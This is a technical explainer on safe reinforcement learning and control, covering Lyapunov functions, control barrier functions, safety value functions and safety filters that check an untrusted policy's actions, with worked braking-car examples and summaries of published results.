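In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Probabilistic Reachability and Safety Specifications*, Huh and Yang (2020) use this version to learn which states are safe when the agent has no model. They call a state safe if some policy keeps the risk from that state at or below a limit ω. Here L is an upper bound on risk, and it must not exceed ω in any state that is safe under the current policy. The argument about costs then shows that these states are also safe under the next policy, so the safe set can grow but never shrink.

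The safest policy explores poorly because it avoids the edge of the known set, where the agent has the most to learn. Huh and Yang therefore train a second policy that takes as much risk as the Lyapunov condition permits. In their example, an agent in a corridor knows that moving left is safe but has never been to the right. It assumes that every move right will end in an error, and limits the risk from its current position to at most ω by moving right with probability ω. If the agent gets back safely, it can add a state to the safe set.

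They tested the method with ω = 20%, first on a point that accelerates along a line. After 100 million steps, the agent with the exploring policy had correctly identified 44% of the safe states on average, compared with 34% for ordinary Q-learning. On a simulated arm with two joints, the agent with the exploring policy wrongly classified 4.1% of all states as safe, compared with 7.3% for ordinary learning and 5.2% for the Lyapunov method without the exploring policy.

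According to the theory, no state should be wrongly classified as safe. This happens because the proof assumes exact risk estimates, while the agent has only approximate ones. A 20% limit would also be far too high for most machines that can hurt someone. With a stricter limit, the exploring policy would cross the edge less often.

### What later work has kept

*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) traces how researchers have used these ideas since. Researchers still require L to fall, but they often no longer write L by hand. In *Temporal Attention for Adaptive Control of Euler-Lagrange Systems with Unobservable Memory* (2026), for example, the agent may take only actions that satisfy such a rule, but it learns the Lyapunov function at the same time as the policy. Researchers also still limit expected cost, as in *Sampling-Based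 Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

Other methods penalize breaking the rule instead of forbidding it. They lower the agent's reward when L rises, or add the rise to the error that training minimizes. Kushwaha and Biron find this approach easy to combine with standard algorithms, but as with any penalty, the agent can still break the rule when the benefit outweighs the penalty.

They also list open problems. Many methods with proofs, including Chow and colleagues', require a safe initial policy. A strict condition may leave the agent with no permitted action. A learned L may also decrease in the states the agent saw in training but increase in others.

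### Settling and avoiding at once

Many tasks require both properties. In a stabilise-avoid problem, the system must stay out of F forever and also converge to a set of target states. *Solving Reach- and Stabilize-Avoid Problems Using Discounted Reachability* (Li, Gong and Herbert, 2025) contrasts this with a reach-avoid problem, where the system only has to enter the target once and avoid F until then. Afterwards it may leave the target or enter F.

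So and Fan (2023), in *Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the difference between reaching a target and staying there with a point that moves along a line and must get to position 1. Under the policy that gets it there soonest, the point arrives at speed and overshoots repeatedly without ever settling. Under a policy designed to stabilise it, the point takes longer to arrive but stays. Ganai and colleagues note in their survey that methods for reach-avoid problems are sufficient if the target contains only equilibrium states.

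A function that proves settling and a function that proves safety each permit only certain actions, and So and Fan point out that in some states no action satisfies both. The policy must then give up either settling or safety. A safe state may also have no safe route to the target. For example, a car without a reverse gear in a dead-end alley can only stand still. *Stable and Safe Reinforcement Learning via a Barrier-Lyapunov Actor-Critic Approach* (2023) excludes tasks that contain such states.

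So and Fan instead train a single policy to minimise the total cost of being away from the target, subject to never entering F. They tested it on a simulated F-16 fighter jet with 17 state variables. The jet had to settle at an altitude between 50 and 150 feet inside a corridor 400 feet wide. From random starts, it avoided error states 82% of the time and settled 84% of the time. A standard method that adjusts a penalty during training avoided error states 83% of the time but settled only 1% of the time. Some of the starts may have been unrecoverable, so 100% safety may have been impossible. The policy has no certificate, and So and Fan leave for future work a proof that it settles under constraints.

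Li and colleagues prove that their method finds exactly the states from which a system can settle safely, even under the worst disturbance. The method combines a reach-avoid strategy with a Lyapunov-like value function that determines whether the system can settle. This function multiplies the system's distance from the target by a factor that grows exponentially with time, then takes the highest value the product ever reaches. The result is finite only if the distance shrinks at least as fast as the factor grows. Since a disturbance may keep pushing the system away from any single point, they measure the distance to the smallest set in which the controller can hold the system. They demonstrated the method on a model of a car with three state variables.

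### Where Lyapunov functions come from

All of this requires a suitable L, and critics object that such functions are hard to find. Theorems guarantee that a stable system has one under broad conditions, but they don't show how to construct it, and Fu, Li and You (2026) note in *SLyM* that there is no general method for doing so. There are, however, several good places to look for one.

For a linear system, such as the weight on the spring, finding L takes only some algebra. Write L = ax₁² + bx₁x₂ + cx₂², with three unknown numbers. Then

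L′ = −bx₁² + (2a − b − 2c)x₁x₂ + (b − 2c)x₂².

For this to equal −x₁² − x₂², b and c must be 1 and a must be 1.5, which gives the function used above. A nonlinear system usually behaves almost like a linear one close to its equilibrium, so the same algebra gives a candidate there. The designer then checks how large a level set the candidate works for. In Tedrake's example with x′ = −x + x³, the candidate ½x² recovers the whole region of attraction.

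A mechanical system's energy is a candidate Lyapunov function because friction can only reduce it. But a motor can add energy, so the physical energy of a controlled machine may rise.

Reinforcement learning produces candidates of its own. If v(x) is the total cost that a policy will pay from state x onwards, then

v(x) = cost(x) + v(next state).

Each step therefore lowers v by the cost of that step. If the cost is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere, v is a Lyapunov function wherever it is finite. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) uses such a v as its candidate Lyapunov function for an agent that explores with an uncertain model. If future costs are discounted, however, v can rise. With a discount factor of 0.99, a state with v = 10 and a cost of 0.05 leads to a state with v = (10 − 0.05)/0.99, or about 10.05.

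Checking a candidate L can be as hard as finding one, because L′ must be negative in infinitely many states. For polynomials, a sum-of-squares program finds and checks candidates together. It searches for coefficients that make both L and −L′ sums of squares, like 1.25x₁² + (x₂ + x₁/2)², which can't be negative. Computers can solve this kind of optimisation problem efficiently at moderate sizes. *LQR-Trees* (Tedrake, Manchester and colleagues, 2009) used such programs to compute regions of stability for many simple controllers, each valid only locally, and joined them into one policy that covers much more of the state space.

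The method has limits even for polynomial systems, because some converge from every state but have no polynomial Lyapunov function, as Fu and colleagues point out. Other researchers therefore train neural networks to represent L, and language models can now propose formulas for it. In *Global Lyapunov functions*, Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024) trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on artificial examples with known solutions. The transformer did better than existing solvers and people on polynomial systems, and it also found new Lyapunov functions for non-polynomial systems.

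In SLyM, a small language model suggests terms for L, such as x₁² or x₂² multiplied by an exponential, and an optimisation program then calculates the coefficients. Fu and colleagues tested it on 109 systems from the control literature, with five minutes for each. It found an acceptable function for 92 of them, compared with 68 for SOSTOOLS, a standard sum-of-squares program, and 41 for Alfarano and colleagues' transformer. On 600 artificial systems, SLyM succeeded with 326 and SOSTOOLS with 174. Some checks were numerical tests rather than formal proofs, so an accepted function may still need proof before anyone relies on it.

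This kind of search looks for any function that proves stability, without regard to F. For the spring, L and the energy both prove stability but certify different starting states. A designer who wants to avoid error states should therefore compare several candidates or include F in the search.

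## How do barrier functions connect reachability with Lyapunov theory?

A designer who only wants to avoid the error states F may not need the proof of convergence that a Lyapunov function L has to provide, and the safety value function V takes a lot of computation. A control barrier function h(x) proves only that the system can be kept in one chosen set, which is enough if the set contains no error states. The designer can check h state by state, like L, without first fixing a policy.

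In their survey *Control Barrier Functions*, Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) borrow two terms from computer science: safety, which means that bad things never happen, and liveness, which means that good things eventually happen. They treat convergence to a goal as a kind of liveness, and propose barrier functions as the safety equivalent of Lyapunov functions.

### Nagumo's theorem

Let C be the set of states where h is zero or more, so that h is zero on its edge. A system can't leave C without crossing the edge, so only its motion there matters. In 1942 the mathematician Mitio Nagumo proved that a system x′ = f(x) that starts in C stays in C if and only if

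h′ ≥ 0 wherever h = 0.

Like L′, h′ is a rate of change as the system moves. The condition means that the motion on the edge never points outwards.

The theorem requires the slope of h to be nonzero on the edge of C. Suppose x moves to the right at speed 1 and C contains every x up to 0. With h = −x, the rate h′ is −1 at the edge, which shows that the system leaves C. The function h = −x³ describes the same set, but its slope at 0 is zero, so h′ is zero there and the test passes even though the system leaves C.

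With a controller, each state on the edge needs only one available action that satisfies h′ ≥ 0. But a policy that follows only this rule may not respond to the edge until the system reaches it, and must then respond immediately. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) point out in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* that such policies are discontinuous and may chatter, meaning that they switch rapidly back and forth.

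Earlier barrier methods avoided this by requiring h′ ≥ 0 everywhere in C. That is much stricter than necessary, because h can then never decrease, so even a system in the middle of C is not allowed to move closer to the edge.

### A speed limit near the edge

The modern definition lets h fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. A function h is a control barrier function if, in every state in C,

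max over actions of h′ ≥ −α(h),

where α is a function that is zero at zero and increases with h. Deep inside C, α(h) is large and the system may head for the edge quickly. On the edge, α(h) is zero and the condition becomes Nagumo's. If there is a disturbance, the designer takes the worst case over disturbances after the agent's choice, as in reachability analysis.

The usual choice is α(h) = γh, with a positive constant γ. A policy that always obeys the condition then guarantees

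h at time t ≥ (h at the start) × e^(−γt).

With γ = 1, for example, h can lose at most 63% of its value in the first second and 63% of the remainder in the next, so it never reaches zero. Ames and colleagues' theorem assumes a Lipschitz continuous policy, which rules out sudden jumps in the action.

The name comes from optimisation, where a barrier is a function that rises to infinity at the edge of the permitted region. The first modern control barrier functions, such as 1/h, also did this. Researchers now usually prefer h itself, which stays finite and is also defined outside C.

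The barrier condition applies throughout C, while Nagumo's applies only on the edge. Ames and colleagues prove that the barrier condition is no stricter if C is bounded and includes its edge, and h has a nonzero slope on that edge. In that case, if some policy keeps the system in C, then h satisfies the barrier condition for some α. To construct α, they find the fastest rate at which h falls in any state where h lies between 0 and r, and choose α(r) to be at least that rate.

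In an unbounded set there may be no fastest rate. Their counterexample is the system

x₁′ = −x₂/2, x₂′ = 1 − x₁³, with h = x₂ − x₁².

The rate of change of h is h′ = x₁h + 1. On the edge of C, where h = 0, this rate is 1, so the system never leaves C. But where h = 1, the rate is x₁ + 1, which falls without limit as x₁ decreases, so no value of α(1) is large enough.

### Comparison with Lyapunov's condition

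A control Lyapunov function is a Lyapunov function that has to decrease under at least one available action, rather than under a fixed policy. Its definition closely resembles that of h.

| | Control Lyapunov function L | Control barrier function h |
|---|---|---|
| Values | Zero at the goal, positive elsewhere | Positive inside C, zero on its edge, negative outside |
| Some action achieves | L′ ≤ −α(L) | h′ ≥ −α(h) |
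| Effect | L has to fall | h may fall, but not too fast |
| Sets the system can't leave | Every level set where the condition holds | C, but not necessarily smaller sets inside it |
| Conclusion | The system converges to the goal | The system stays in C |

A Lyapunov function can easily be turned into a barrier function. If L never rises in the level set where L ≤ c, then h = c − L never falls there, so h satisfies the barrier condition for any α. For the weight on the spring, h = 1.25 − L certifies the same region between the two walls as L did, apart from the two points where the region's edge touches them.

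A barrier function can also provide a Lyapunov function. Suppose the barrier condition holds both inside C and in the states around it. Outside C, h is negative, so −α(h) is positive and h has to rise. The function that equals −h outside C and zero inside is therefore a Lyapunov function for the whole set C. If a gust of wind or a model error pushes the system out of C, the system moves back towards it. Ames and colleagues consider this an important practical advantage, but it depends on the agent having a strong enough action outside C.

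### The braking car with a barrier function

The braking car's safety value function, the distance left over after full braking, also works as a barrier function:

h = x − v²/(2a).

As before, h′ = −v + (v/a) × u when the car brakes at a rate u. At 20 metres from the wall, with a speed of 10 m/s and maximum braking of 5 m/s², h is 10 and h′ is −10 + 2u. With α(h) = γh, the barrier condition is

−10 + 2u ≥ −10γ, or u ≥ 5 − 5γ.

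The table shows what this means for three values of γ. The last column applies if the car holds its speed of 10 m/s until it has to brake.

| γ | Condition on braking at 20 m | Braking starts at |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | At least 2.5 m/s² | 30 m |
| 1 | None required, but no acceleration | 20 m |
| 2 | None required, and the car may accelerate at up to 5 m/s² | 15 m |

With γ = 2, the driver is free to do anything at 20 metres, provided the car can't accelerate faster than 5 m/s².

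The set C is the same in all three cases, and at h = 0 each condition requires full braking. The constant γ only determines how early the car starts to slow down. With a larger γ, the driver keeps control for longer, but the car must brake harder later, which leaves less time to correct an error in the model. As γ grows without limit, the distance at which braking starts approaches 10 metres, the last point at which the car can still stop. Setting γ = 0 requires h′ ≥ 0 everywhere, which would force the car to brake at full strength even 500 metres away.

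Outside C, where h is negative, the condition requires h to rise. But full braking can only stop h from falling, so a car outside C can't enter it while moving towards the wall. The condition does hold inside C, which is enough to keep a car that starts there inside.

### Why the raw constraint fails

The designer has already written down the constraint function l = x, so it would be convenient to use that as h. However, its rate of change is

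h′ = −v,

which doesn't depend on the braking rate u. At 2 metres and 10 m/s, with γ = 1, the condition is −10 ≥ −2, which is false whatever the driver does. A larger γ would make it true at this state but not closer to the wall. No α can work, because the set where x ≥ 0 includes unrecoverable states and so isn't invariant under any policy.

Braking changes the speed, and only the speed changes the distance. Control engineers say that x has relative degree two, because they have to differentiate it twice before the action appears. Most constraints on a robot's position are of this kind. Ames and colleagues describe a method called an exponential control barrier function, which applies the barrier condition more than once. For the car, the designer first requires h₁ = px − v to be zero or more, with p a positive constant, so that the permitted speed shrinks with the distance. Applying the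 condition to h₁, with γ = p, gives

u ≥ 2pv − p²x.

The formula now includes the action, and the car stays clear of the wall if it can always brake as hard as the formula requires. With p = 1, a car at 20 metres and 10 m/s must not accelerate, just as before. At 12 metres and the same speed, the formula requires braking of at least 8 m/s². The car can manage only 5, although that would be enough to stop it with 2 metres to spare. No available action satisfies the formula here because the formula doesn't include the braking limit. In 2016, Ames and colleagues described the design of barrier functions for such systems with limited actions as an open question. The stopping-distance function avoids the problem because its formula includes the limit a.

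### Barrier functions and the safe set

It is no coincidence that the car's V is also a barrier function. Once V has settled, the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs inequality guarantees an action for which V′ ≥ 0 wherever V is differentiable. Since −α(V) is zero or less in the safe set, it follows that

max over actions of V′ ≥ 0 ≥ −α(V).

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2021) point out in *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* that V therefore satisfies the barrier condition for every choice of α.

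Another barrier function h may certify only part of the safe set. Every state it certifies is safe, because the safe set is the largest controlled invariant set without error states. Some of the other states may also be safe, and only V shows which ones are.

One way to construct a valid h is to fix a backup policy and take the lowest value of l that the system would reach under it. V is defined the same way, but with the best policy. Ames and colleagues report that the result is a barrier function if l and the dynamics under the policy are smooth and the lowest value occurs at a single state. For the car, full braking gives V, while braking at only 4 m/s² gives h = x − v²/8. At 12 metres and 10 m/s, this h is −0.5 although V is 2, so h is valid but fails to certify a safe state.

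Engineers often write h by hand without being sure that it satisfies the condition. Tonkens and Herbert (2022), in *Refining Control Barrier Functions through Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, call such a function a candidate and start the grid computation of V from it rather than from the usual l. If the candidate's set lies inside the safe set, every intermediate result does too, so a robot can use these results before the computation has finished. If the candidate's set is too large, the computation gradually removes the unsafe states.

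In one simulated test of this method, a car with cruise control had to keep a safe distance from a slower car ahead. The candidate used the distance needed to slow to the other car's speed but ignored air and rolling resistance. These forces help a car slow down, so the candidate was safe but too cautious, especially at high speed. Refining it let the car hold its desired 24 m/s for longer. Starting the refinement from l instead and stopping it equally early produced a function that let the car break the constraint. In another simulation, a hand-written function let a drone crash during one task and kept it from reaching a safe goal in another, and refinement corrected both faults. The method still needs a grid, so it has the usual limit of about six state variables.

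### Control barrier-value functions

Choosing actions to maximise V can make the car brake harder than it needs to. At 25 metres and 10 m/s, it would immediately brake at full strength, because braking any less lowers V. Filters that step in only when V is almost zero avoid this, but their sudden switch to the safest action makes the motion jerky.

Choi and colleagues instead build the barrier condition into the definition of the value function. Their control barrier-value function B is the highest value that the best policy can guarantee for

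the minimum over time of e^(γs) × l,

where s is the time that has passed since the start. Ordinary discounting makes later values count for less, whereas this factor makes them count for more. The table shows its effect on the car at 25 metres and 10 m/s, with γ = 0.5 and full braking.

| Time | Distance l | Weighted distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 25 m | 25 |
| 1 s | 17.5 m | 28.9 |
| 2 s | 15 m | 40.8 |

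The lowest distance is 15, so V = 15. The lowest weighted distance is 25, so B = 25, the same as l. B equals l as long as the driver can keep l from falling faster than the weighting factor grows, because the weighted distance is then lowest at the present moment. The condition B′ ≥ −γB is then −10 ≥ −12.5, which is true, so the driver may do anything for the moment. With V as the barrier function and the same γ, the car would already have to brake at 1.25 m/s².

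The factor is always positive, so it never changes the sign of l. B is therefore zero or more in exactly the same states as V, and it recovers the whole safe set for the chosen horizon. It satisfies almost the same equation as V:

min{ l − B, ∂B/∂t + max over u of min over d of ∂B/∂x · f(x, u, d) + γB } = 0.

The only new term is γB, so setting γ = 0 gives back the equation for V. The same grid solvers work for both equations, and in both cases the computation grows exponentially with the state dimension.

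Choi and colleagues first tried this on a double integrator, a point that moves along a line while the agent controls its acceleration, up to 0.5 in either direction. A disturbance could change the velocity by up to 0.2. They compared γ = 0, 0.2 and 0.5 over a horizon of 5 seconds. Larger values let the point move closer to the edge of the safe set, and with γ = 0.5 it reached its target. In a separate test, the point stayed within the constraint even under the worst disturbance.

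They also used a Dubins car, which drives at constant speed and can only steer. It had to pass an obstacle and reach a goal. With B, it steered more smoothly than with the policy that switches at the last moment, and still arrived in time. They also compared B with an ordinary barrier function, V with an infinite horizon. Both kept the car safe, but only B let it reach the goal. This is partly because B guaranteed safety only until the end of the horizon, while the ordinary barrier function had to keep the car safe forever, which is harder for a car that cannot stop. These single demonstrations illustrate the theory but don't show how often the method succeeds.

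### Problems with an infinite horizon

If the system remains in F, where l is negative, the growing factor makes the product fall without limit as the horizon of B lengthens. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2023) warn in *A Forward Reachability Perspective on Control Barrier Functions and Discount Factors* that an infinite horizon may make B unbounded or discontinuous and give its equation several solutions. A numerical solver may therefore converge to a solution that doesn't describe the safe set.

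One proposal is to work forwards from a set of starting states instead of backwards from F. The forward tube contains the states that the system can reach only by passing through the starting set, if the controller acts to keep the tube small and the disturbance acts to enlarge it. The weighting factor now shrinks towards the past, so the value function is bounded and its equation has only one solution. This value function satisfies the barrier condition wherever it is differentiable. Conversely, any valid barrier function with α(h) = γh is a value function of this kind inside its own set.

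If the tube has a smooth edge, it is the smallest controlled invariant set with a smooth edge that contains the starting set. If it has corners, the system may escape through them. For a double integrator that starts anywhere in a circle of positions and velocities, the tube has two such corners. Choi and colleagues therefore look for a smooth function that is at least as large as the value function and satisfies the barrier condition, which gives a slightly larger set that the system can't leave.

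### Barrier functions with kinks

Ordinary barrier functions must be differentiable, but V often has kinks and safe sets often have corners. Requiring the barrier condition only where the gradient exists is not enough to guarantee safety.

Suppose a current carries a boat at 1 metre per second into a channel that narrows to a point, and the boat can steer sideways at up to 2 metres per second. At a distance y from the point, the banks are y metres to either side of the centre line. If the boat is at sideways position x, its sideways gap to the nearer bank is h = y − |x|. Away from the centre line, steering towards the centre raises h by 2 metres per second while the current lowers it by 1, so the barrier condition holds. On the centre line, h has a kink, so its slope is undefined. The condition therefore holds almost everywhere, but the boat is still certain to run aground because steering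 sideways can't stop the current carrying it towards the point.

*Viscosity CBFs* (Hirsch, Fernández Fisac and Herbert, 2025) uses a generalised condition that handles such cases. At a kink, the barrier condition must hold with the slope of every smooth function that touches h from above. On the boat's centre line, one of these functions is flat in the sideways direction, so it falls at 1 metre per second however the boat steers. With γ = 1, the condition therefore fails within a metre of the point, which correctly rules out h.

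It also accepts useful functions that the ordinary definition excludes. In one of Hirsch and colleagues' examples, F contains every x with |x| ≥ 1, and h = 1 − |x| is the signed distance to F. Even under the best action, the system drifts outwards, but it slows down so much near F that it never reaches it. h fails to be an ordinary barrier function only because it isn't differentiable at 0.

Their main theorem states that, for a continuous function h that is never negative, three properties are equivalent:

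- h satisfies the generalised barrier condition, which makes it a "viscosity" barrier function.
- If h replaces l in the definition of the barrier-value function B, the result is h again for every horizon.
- From any state where h is positive, the agent can keep h from falling faster than α permits. For α(h) = γh, this means that h at time t is at least θ × (h at the start) × e^(−γt), for any chosen θ below 1.

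So the functions that can give this guarantee are exactly the barrier-value functions that don't change with the horizon. The restriction to nonnegative functions matters little, because the designer can replace every negative value of h with zero. The theorem also assumes Lipschitz dynamics, a closed and bounded set of actions, a locally Lipschitz α, and no disturbance.

The factor θ is needed because a valid barrier function doesn't guarantee that a Lipschitz policy can keep the system safe. Suppose x′ = u, where u can only be −1 or 1, and h = 1 − x². The agent can stay between −1 and 1 by switching direction. But a Lipschitz policy can't jump between two values, so it must have the same value everywhere, and the system eventually leaves the interval.

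The edge of C can also cause problems. In another counterexample, C is a disc with radius 1 in which the agent moves straight up or down at speed 1 and can't stop. From the rightmost point of the disc, either move takes it outside, although h = 1 − x₁² − x₂² satisfies the barrier condition. The theorem therefore guarantees only that the agent can stay where h is strictly positive. This counterexample would fail if the agent could also choose speeds between −1 and 1, because it could then stop.

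Hirsch and colleagues also show that the larger of two viscosity barrier functions with the same α is itself a viscosity barrier function with that α. For the spring, this combines the certificates from L and the energy into one function, the larger of 1.25 − L and 0.5 minus the energy. The smaller of two barrier functions need not be a barrier function. In the narrowing channel, y − x is a valid barrier function for one bank and y + x for the other, but the smaller of the two is the function that failed. A designer therefore can't handle several obstacles by finding a barrier function for each and taking the minimum, even though taking the minimum works for the constraint function l.

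### The three certificates compared

The table compares V for an infinite horizon with a Lyapunov function for a given policy and a control barrier function.

| | Safety value function V | Lyapunov function L | Control barrier function h |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it proves | Which states are safe and which are lost | The system settles at the goal, and stays out of F if the level set contains no error states | The system can be held in C |
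| States it certifies | The whole safe set | A level set inside the region of attraction | Part or all of the safe set |
| What has to hold | An exact equation in every state | L falls as the system moves | Some action keeps h from falling faster than α(h) |
| What the designer needs | A model, l, and limits on actions and disturbances | A model, an equilibrium and a policy | A model, limits on actions, and a set C without error states |
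| How to build it | Work backwards from l on a grid, or approximate | Solve for it in linear systems, or try energy, a policy's future cost or sums of squares | Use a stopping distance, c − L or a backup policy, or refine a candidate on a grid |
| What it leaves open | Whether the system settles | Whether states outside the level set are safe | Whether the system settles, and whether states outside C are safe |

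## How can a safety filter let an untrusted policy act?

Barrier functions and safety value functions show which actions are safe, whatever policy proposes them. A safety filter uses them to check each action an unverified policy proposes before the machine carries it out, and changes any action that could lead to an error state. The policy may be a neural network, a program that is still learning, or a human driver.

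A filter has a monitor that checks whether the proposed action is safe, a rule that determines what happens if it isn't, and usually a backup policy that supplies a safe action. In aviation this arrangement is better known as run-time assurance. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022), its main advantage is that engineers have to verify only the filter. That task doesn't get harder when the policy becomes more complex, and they don't have to repeat it when the policy changes.

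This matters most where the required level of safety is far beyond what testing can show. In commercial aviation, safety rules cover any failure expected more often than about once in a billion flight hours. Confirming such a rate by testing alone, at 95% confidence, would take around 3 billion flight hours without a failure, and the testing would have to start again if the policy were retrained.

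### Switching at the last moment

The simplest filter lets the agent act freely until the safety value function V reaches zero, then switches to the policy that maximises V. For the car that brakes at up to 5 m/s², a driver travelling at 10 m/s stays in control until the car is 10 metres from the wall, where the filter applies full braking. Engineers call this filter "least restrictive", because a filter that intervened any later could not guarantee safety. Fisac and colleagues' drone learned to fly under such a filter.

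A computer checks V only at intervals, so V can fall below zero between checks. Suppose the filter checks ten times a second and the driver accelerates at 5 m/s² from 10 m/s. In a tenth of a second, the car covers 1.025 metres and its stopping distance grows by the same amount, so V falls by 2.05 metres. A filter that intervened only once V reached zero could therefore act up to about 2 metres too late.

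To avoid this, the filter can check the state that the action would lead to. On the small grid, a car 5 cells from the wall at speed 2 will be 3 cells away after the next step. V will be 2 if the agent brakes, 0 if it holds its speed, and −3 if it accelerates. The filter permits braking and holding speed, but replaces acceleration with braking.

Last-moment switching can also cause chatter. Suppose the designer computed V for a wet road, where the car brakes at only 4 m/s², but the road is dry and the car brakes at 5 m/s². At 10 m/s, full braking then raises V by 2.5 metres per second, so the filter soon returns control to the driver. If the driver holds the speed, V falls by 10 metres per second and the filter brakes again. The car switches rapidly between full braking and none, braking about four fifths of the time.

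Hobbs and colleagues warn that chatter can wear out actuators, interrupt other components and make passengers uncomfortable. One remedy is latching, which keeps the backup policy in control until a separate condition holds, such as the car slowing to half its speed. Another blends the agent's action with the backup action as the system nears the edge of the safe set.

### Changing the action as little as possible

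A filter can avoid most of this switching by correcting the agent's action instead of replacing it. Among all the actions that satisfy the barrier condition, it picks the one closest to what the agent proposed:

minimise ‖u − u_agent‖² subject to h′ ≥ −α(h).

In many machines, the action affects the rates of change linearly, so h′ = p + q · u. Here p is the rate at which h would change if the action were zero, and q lists how strongly each control affects h. The quantity to minimise is then quadratic and the constraint is linear. This makes it a quadratic program, which a computer can solve fast enough to run at every control step. If the limits on the actions don't come into play, the solution is

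u = u_agent + q × max(0, −α(h) − p − q · u_agent) / ‖q‖².

The second expression in the maximum is the amount by which the agent's action falls short of the barrier condition. If there is no shortfall, the filter leaves the action unchanged. Otherwise it changes the action just enough to meet the condition, with the largest changes to the controls that affect h most.

If the braking car is 20 metres from the wall and moving at 10 m/s, and α(h) = 0.5h, then h = 10, p = −10 and q = 2. When the driver brakes at 1 m/s², the shortfall is −5 + 10 − 2 = 3. The filter adds 2 × 3/4 = 1.5, so the car brakes at 2.5 m/s². The filter changes nothing if the driver already brakes at 3 m/s². The filter's braking is gentler but starts earlier, at 30 metres from the wall instead of 10.

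The program may have no solution, either because h is not a true barrier function or because the designer has added a constraint for each obstacle and no action satisfies them all. A filter used in practice therefore needs a rule for this case, such as switching to a backup policy.

### Racing drivers under two filters

Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, compared these two ways of intervening in a realistic racing game with 83 drivers. An error state was any state in which the car was off the track or touching another car. The game's equations of motion were not available, so the researchers couldn't calculate h′. They instead trained a neural network to estimate Q(x, u), which is the safety value of taking action u in state x and acting as safely as possible afterwards. Their filter picks the action closest to the driver's that satisfies

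Q(x, u) ≥ κV(x),

where κ is a constant between 0 and 1. They chose 0.7, which means that V may lose at most 30% of its value in one step. As long as V is zero or more, at least one action always qualifies, because the safest action has Q = V.

The learned Q was not accurate enough to rely on everywhere. The filter's safety record was unsatisfactory when it searched all possible actions. It performed better when it considered only 2,000 actions on the line between the driver's action and a learned backup policy's action.

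Each participant drove for ten minutes with one of the two filters or with none, knowing only that an AI might help them. Both filters used the same learned Q, so they differed only in how they intervened. The table gives the change to the driver's input as a distance combining steering, throttle and brake, each scaled from −1 to 1.

| | Last-moment switching | Smallest change |
|---|---|---|
| Share of driving time with an intervention | 19.7% | 30.3% |
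| Average change to the driver's input | 0.305 | 0.184 |

The smallest-change filter intervened more often but more gently than the other filter, and its drivers felt more in control and rated the drive as smoother. They were also more satisfied than drivers with the other filter or with none. They had almost no failures, significantly fewer than unassisted drivers, but the two filters didn't differ significantly in safety. The groups' rates of collision with other cars didn't differ significantly either, so the measurable gain over unassisted driving was in staying on the track.

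Oh and colleagues conclude that their filter doesn't reduce the driver's sense of control compared with no filter. They found no significant difference between groups of 29 and 25 people, which is fairly weak evidence that the sense of control is equal. The filter also isn't guaranteed to prevent collisions. They trained it against ordinary opponents because a hostile car alongside can always force a crash, so a filter that guarded against hostile cars would make overtaking impossible.

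All participants then drove for five more minutes without help. The average lap time increased in both filter groups, while the unassisted group kept improving. The difference was not statistically significant, but it is what one would expect if drivers had come to rely on the filter.

### Simulating the backup policy

The filters described so far need V or h for every state the system might visit. A filter with a good backup policy doesn't need them, because it only has to simulate that policy from the present state. The simulation must end in a terminal set, specified by the designer, where the backup policy can keep the system safe. For vehicles that can't stop, Hobbs and colleagues suggest safe circles for an aeroplane and safe orbits for a spacecraft.

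Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, review three designs that work this way. One is model predictive shielding, which repeats these steps at every check:

1. Simulate the agent's policy for one control interval.
2. Continue the simulation with the backup policy for a fixed time.
3. If the simulated system avoids every error state and ends in the terminal set, let the agent act for one interval.
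4. Otherwise, run the backup policy.

If the backup policy works from the starting state, it will always remain available, because the filter lets the agent act only when a simulation shows that the backup policy will still work afterwards. If this check fails, the backup policy takes over in a state where an earlier simulation showed that it works.

A design called gatekeeper changes only the first step. It tries many durations for the agent's part of the simulation, then lets the agent act for the longest one that keeps the whole plan safe.

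Backup barrier functions use the simulation differently. The filter calculates h, the lowest value of l under the backup policy, with an extra term for the terminal set. It then solves a quadratic program for the action closest to the agent's that satisfies the constraints. These constraints apply at many points along the simulated path, so the filter also has to calculate how changing the current action would shift each point. The backup policy determines the constraints, but the machine never has to follow it.

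A level crossing shows how much the duration matters. A car is travelling at 10 m/s towards tracks that lie 12 to 16 metres ahead, and a train will arrive in 10 seconds. The backup policy stops the car in 10 metres. With a control interval of half a second, model predictive shielding simulates 5 metres of driving followed by 10 metres of braking. The car would stop at 15 metres, on the tracks, so the filter brakes at once and the car waits for the train. Gatekeeper also simulates a full second of driving before braking. The car would then stop at 20 metres, past the tracks, so gatekeeper lets it cross.

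### Which backup filter intervenes least

Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper accepts the agent's action in every state where model predictive shielding does, because one control interval is among the durations gatekeeper tries. Gatekeeper also accepts the action wherever a backup barrier function does, except possibly at the edge of that region.

They then tested all three in simulation. In one scenario, a robot had to travel along a narrow hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly swept through at twice the robot's top speed. The backup policy was to hide in a pocket in the wall. In the other, a car drove along a clear motorway lane with another vehicle in the next lane, and the backup policy was to change to an empty lane further over. The table gives averages over five runs.

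| | Backup barrier function | Model predictive shielding | Gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway: agent's action unchanged | 28.8% | 55.3% | 87.5% |
| Hallway: reached the goal | No | No | Yes |
| Motorway: agent's action unchanged | 60.8% | 67.5% | 100% |

With the other two filters, the hallway robot went back to the pocket every time the obstacle approached, so it stayed safe but never arrived. On the motorway, these filters made the car change lanes even though its own lane was clear, because they tested the agent's action by whether the lane change would still work.

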